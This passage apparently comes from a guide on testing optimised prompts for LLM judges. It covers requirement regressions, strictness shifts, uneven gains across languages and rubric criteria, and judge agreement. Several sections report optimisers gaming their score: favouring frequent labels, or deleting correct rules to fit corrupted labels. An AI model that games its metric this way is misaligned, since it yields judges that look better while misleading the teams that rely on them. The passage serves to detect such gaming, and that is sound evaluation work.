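Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, found a less obvious version of the problem. Their October 2026 study was preregistered, meaning that they fixed the hypotheses and tests before the main runs. They ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on two question-answering datasets and one instruction-following dataset, so the study did not involve judging. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions. The starting prompt for the question-answering tasks required:

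- a JSON object (a format that programs can read) and nothing else
- on HotpotQA, citations of the paragraphs that supported the answer
- the answer "UNANSWERABLE" when the text did not contain enough information
- at most 20 words in the answer

The optimisers received a score only for the answer itself. Han and Kim then counted new violations, where the old prompt met a requirement and the new one did not, and repairs, where the reverse happened:

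$$\text{net regression} = \frac{\text{new violations} - \text{repairs}}{\text{test items}}$$

On HotpotQA, all three optimisers seemed to make performance much worse. The first three rows of the table show the original results, in per cent or percentage points, and the last three show results for the same prompts with a higher limit on response length.

| Limit | Measure | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
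|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | Exact answers | 19.3 | 53.6 | 40.6 | 51.7 |
| 200 tokens | No readable answer | 0.7 | 27.5 | 47.0 | 13.9 |
| 200 tokens | Net regression in citations | | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
| 1,024 tokens | Exact answers | 19.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 54.9 |
| 1,024 tokens | No readable answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,024 tokens | Net regression in citations | | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |

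The new prompts led the model to reason at length before writing the JSON object, and the 200-token limit often cut off the response before the object was complete. A response without a readable object counted as violating every requirement on the object's content. Such responses account for 98.4% of the new citation violations. With the higher limit, citations improved slightly, and MIPROv2 went from the least accurate of the three optimisers to the most accurate.

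With the higher limit, between 26% and 62% of responses still had reasoning before the JSON object, compared with 2.7% under the starting prompt. A strict program would reject these responses, but it would also have rejected most responses to the starting prompt because they had formatting marks around the object. The other two datasets showed no similar damage, so the problem may arise mainly where reasoning aloud improves the answers.

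A longer rubric can also lengthen the explanation a judge writes before its verdict. A team should therefore test the new prompt with the output limit and parser it will use in practice, and count the responses that reach the limit. Checking that the prompt still contains the format instruction is not enough. The key phrase of each requirement survived in 61 of Han and Kim's 63 cases.

### A better judge or only a stricter one

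A new prompt may catch more bad replies only because the judge fails more replies of every kind. Marchenko and Somov tested for this with balanced accuracy, which for toxicity is the average of the share of toxic comments flagged and the share of harmless comments passed. Of their 36 prompts for judging comments in English, 31 significantly changed the lower of the two shares; 14 raised it and 17 lowered it. None significantly improved balanced accuracy, and five made it worse.

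In one case, a new prompt raised the judge's accuracy on harmless comments that mention Black people by 22 points, but the share of toxic comments mentioning them that it caught fell from 82.4% to 60.8%. Balanced accuracy across both kinds of comment barely changed, going from 67.7% to 67.9%.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested eight alternatives to the original prompt for a classifier that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. Some were written to correct observed mistakes. Each alternative reduced either false alarms or missed attacks but increased the other, so the team kept the original prompt.

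The shop can separate the two effects by calculating accuracy on good and bad replies separately. If $\pi$ is the share of good replies, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi\,a_{\text{pass}} + (1-\pi)\,a_{\text{fail}}$$

where $a_{\text{pass}}$ is the share of good replies that the judge passes and $a_{\text{fail}}$ the share of bad replies that it fails. The formula also gives the accuracy for a different mix of replies, provided the judge does equally well within each class. The table compares the shop's current prompt with candidate C from APO and prompt D from TextGrad.

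| Prompt | Good replies passed | Bad replies failed | Accuracy if 60% are good | Accuracy if 80% are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 87% | 45% | 70% | 78% |
| C | 72% | 85% | 77% | 74% |
| D | 93% | 68% | 83% | 88% |

Prompt D is more accurate than the current prompt on both good and bad replies, so it is more accurate with any mix of the two. Prompt C is stricter, and it is less accurate than the current prompt when more than 73% of replies are good. The share of good replies in actual use could easily be that high if the shop had collected extra bad replies for labelling.

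Marchenko and Somov also used a control that any team can easily copy. They wrote eleven versions of the starting prompt that differed only in the rule for unsure cases, such as "When unsure, prefer 1 (toxic)". If an optimised prompt does no better than one of these at a similar false-alarm rate, the optimiser has only changed how strict the judge is.

### Uneven gains

An average can also hide losses in one group of examples. Marchenko and Somov's second toxicity task covered six languages, with Gemma 3 12B as the judge. One of GEPA's prompts had these effects on two of them, in per cent:

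| Language | Prompt | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | Starting | 59.9 | 84.3 | 72.1 |
| Amharic | GEPA | 85.0 | 71.4 | 78.2 |
| German | Starting | 79.5 | 75.9 | 77.7 |
| German | GEPA | 68.7 | 80.3 | 74.5 |

The same prompt made the judge stricter in Amharic and more lenient in German. The improvement in Amharic was more than a change in strictness, since the best one-line edit caught only 76% of toxic comments at almost the same false-alarm rate. The German loss is less certain and not significant after correction for testing six languages.

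The judge did worst in Amharic before optimisation and in German afterwards. Comparing only the worst scores would show a gain of 2.4 points, which is not significant, and hide the significant gain of 6.1 points in Amharic. Each group's score should therefore be compared with that group's score before optimisation.

Splitting the test set into many groups makes real changes harder to detect. On a third task, finding contradictions, 17 prompts were significantly better than the starting prompt on the whole test set. When Marchenko and Somov divided the same examples into ten random groups and compared the worst group's scores, typically none of those prompts were significantly better. A team should choose a few important groups in advance and label enough examples of each.

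Optimisation can also improve a judge on some criteria of a rubric and make it worse on others. In Darshan and Divekar's experiment with news summaries, the separately optimised prompts beat the plain one on average. Correlation with the experts rose from 0.256 to 0.363 for consistency, but fell from 0.208 to 0.168 for relevance and from 0.366 to 0.350 for fluency.

Uneven errors matter most when a team uses the judge to compare two systems. Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models expressed deliberately false facts less faithfully than true ones. On the same sentences, the difference was 0.177 points with DeepSeek as the judge and 0.049 with Kimi, so a study that relied on DeepSeek would have reported a much larger effect. A team can check for this by comparing the judge's average error against human scores for each system separately.

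### Agreement between judges

When several judges disagree about an item, the rubric may be ambiguous. It can be clarified without collecting human labels, but the judges may then agree on the wrong reading. In October 2026, Han and Kim tested this in another preregistered study, *Agreement Without Alignment*. They split each rubric into clauses and had five models apply them. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses that caused the most disagreement. As a control, it also rewrote the same number of other clauses, chosen at random.

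On news summaries, the targeted edits raised agreement between the judges from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.577 to 0.646, while the random edits barely changed it. But the judges' rank correlation with the experts changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved by the study's criteria. The random edits led to slightly better agreement with humans than the targeted ones on all three datasets, although none of these differences was clearly greater than chance.

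Han and Kim point out that without labels, the editing model can't determine which reading of an unclear clause the human raters had in mind. Disagreement between judges still helps find such clauses, but the intended meaning has to come from the raters or their written guidelines.

Findings from a customer-support system at the bank Nubank seem at first to contradict this result. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to tune judges that check an AI agent's conversations. For the judge that looked for failures to reissue a bank card, kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini rose from 0.00 to 0.745, and between GPT-5 and o3 it reached 0.950. Agreement with humans also rose. The table shows accuracy against the majority vote of three analysts.

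| What the judge checks | Always the commonest label | Starting prompt | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 51.1 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Collecting the customer's address | 77.8 | 68.9 | 88.9 |
| Checking delivery data | 56.6 | 58.1 | 73.0 |
| Conciseness | 51.1 | 74.0 | 76.9 |

The important difference is that GEPA received the analysts' labels and written reasons, so it could learn how they interpreted the rubric. The size of the gains is less certain. The address check had only 90 conversations, with about 27 in the test set. The optimised judge labelled about 24 of those correctly, and a judge that always gave the most common label would get about 21 right.

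The results for card reissues also contradict each other. Gupta and colleagues explain the kappa of zero by saying that GPT-4.1 mini gave every test item the same label under the starting prompt. But the most common label covers only about half the items, so such a judge could not have an accuracy of 77.8%, and the two figures can't come from the same verdicts. Gupta and colleagues report agreement between judges only for this check, where accuracy rose by 4.2 points, so the study doesn't show whether larger gains in accuracy go with larger gains in agreement between judges.

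### Listing corrected and newly broken cases

The most informative check is a list of every item on which the old and new prompts lead to different verdicts. Suppose the shop makes this list for prompt D. Four of its entries might be:

| Customer | Reply | Humans | Current prompt | Prompt D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I change my delivery address?" | "We love hearing from you and we're always here to help!" | Fail | Pass | Fail | Corrected |
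| "Is the blue kettle in stock?" | "Not until March." | Pass | Fail | Pass | Corrected |
| "How do I wash this wool jumper?" | "Boil it for an hour." | Fail | Fail | Pass | Newly broken |
| "Please cancel my order." | "Done." | Pass | Pass | Fail | Newly broken |

In the full list, D corrects 12 wrong passes and 6 wrong fails but adds 3 new wrong passes and 2 new wrong fails, which accounts for the rise from 70 to 83. The five new errors suggest two faults in the prompt. It doesn't require the answer to be correct, and it mentions questions but not requests. The shop could change the first sentence to "Pass the reply if it correctly answers the customer's question or does what the customer asked." It would then need to run the same tests on the new version as on any other candidate.

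Some differences are only random variation. Kochelka and colleagues ran the same prompt twice on their 540 tuning items, and 11.1% of DeepSeek's scores changed. The shop should therefore rerun each broken case a few times before looking for a cause.

The corrected cases are worth reading too, because the human label may be wrong. In one of Wahi's contract-review systems, a data-loading bug reversed some of the reviewers' decisions. The optimiser then deleted correct rules from the prompt to match the corrupted labels.

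The judge's explanation can show whether an error is in its reasoning or its output. One criterion in Han and Kim's medical data is met only if a reply does not ask follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a test reply failed because it asked such questions, but then marked the criterion as met. Clearer wording of the output options is a better remedy for this kind of error than a longer rubric.

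The shop should make the list from its validation set, so that the test cases stay unread until the prompt is final.

### Reading the prompt for rules about frequent labels

A rule can improve accuracy just by favouring the more common label, as the ban on "unknown" did in the logic puzzles described earlier. Suppose the shop's judge is unsure about 20 replies, of which 12 are good. If it guessed at random, it would judge 10 correctly on average. With the rule "When in doubt, pass the reply", it would judge 12 correctly, but it would miss all 8 bad replies instead of about 4.

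Rules that name a preferred label without giving a reason deserve the most suspicion. *FAPO* (2026) includes an optimised prompt for sorting descriptions of software vulnerabilities into numbered categories. One rule always assigns buffer overflows to "CWE-787, not CWE-121 or CWE-122", even when the description identifies one of those more specific types. Another prefers CWE-77 to CWE-78 for command injection unless the description explicitly mentions operating-system commands, a condition that a person can check in the text.

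The first rule may still be right, because the prompt presents both rules as conventions of the database that supplied the labels. The wording alone isn't enough to tell. One option is to score the prompt with and without the rule on a sample with equal numbers of each label. If the rule helps only on the original mix of labels, it is probably exploiting their frequencies. Another option is to ask the raters, who may have been told to pass doubtful cases.

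The prompt that GEPA wrote for Nubank's address check is easier to defend. It grew from about 12 lines to 80, but its main rules concern the task. For example, the judge should ignore conversations in which nobody needs a new card, and accept a customer's confirmation that the address on file is correct. An analyst can approve or reject each of these rules without looking at the scores.

Worked examples in a prompt also need checking. In the final prompt of Kochelka and colleagues, seven of the eight examples receive the top score, and several each cover one unusual case, such as a sentence in which "his" could refer to the wrong person. Testing the judge on low-scoring items can show whether such examples have made it too lenient.

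### When to keep the old prompt

The old prompt should stay if a McNemar test shows that the gain on fresh items could easily be due to chance. After a switch, new scores can't be compared with earlier ones unless the shop judges its old replies again with the new prompt.

Requiring a new prompt to cause no regressions is too strict. Han and Kim tried a rule that accepted a prompt only if it had no net regression on any unscored requirement. On HotpotQA, the rule rejected all 21 optimised candidates and lost the entire gain in accuracy. In three of the nine runs, even the starting prompt failed the rule when they evaluated it again, because one or two answers had changed. A sensible tolerance for regressions is at least as large as the difference between two runs of the old prompt.

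The decision also depends on how much each kind of mistake harms the shop. Prompt D is more accurate than C, but it passes 13 bad replies, while C passes only 6. If a wrong pass does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a wrong fail, C is the better choice. If a wrong fail does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a wrong pass, C is worse than even the current prompt. The shop should decide how to weigh the two kinds of mistake before it sees the results, and keep the current prompt if the new one adds too many of the more harmful kind.

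The old and optimised prompts need to be compared again if the judge model changes. Marchenko and Somov took four prompts that had significantly improved Gemma's results for its worst group and tested them on GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-235B. None of the gains carried over, and two of the prompts significantly worsened results for that group on at least one of the new models. The old prompt is worth keeping for this reason, and because the mix of human scores can shift after deployment.
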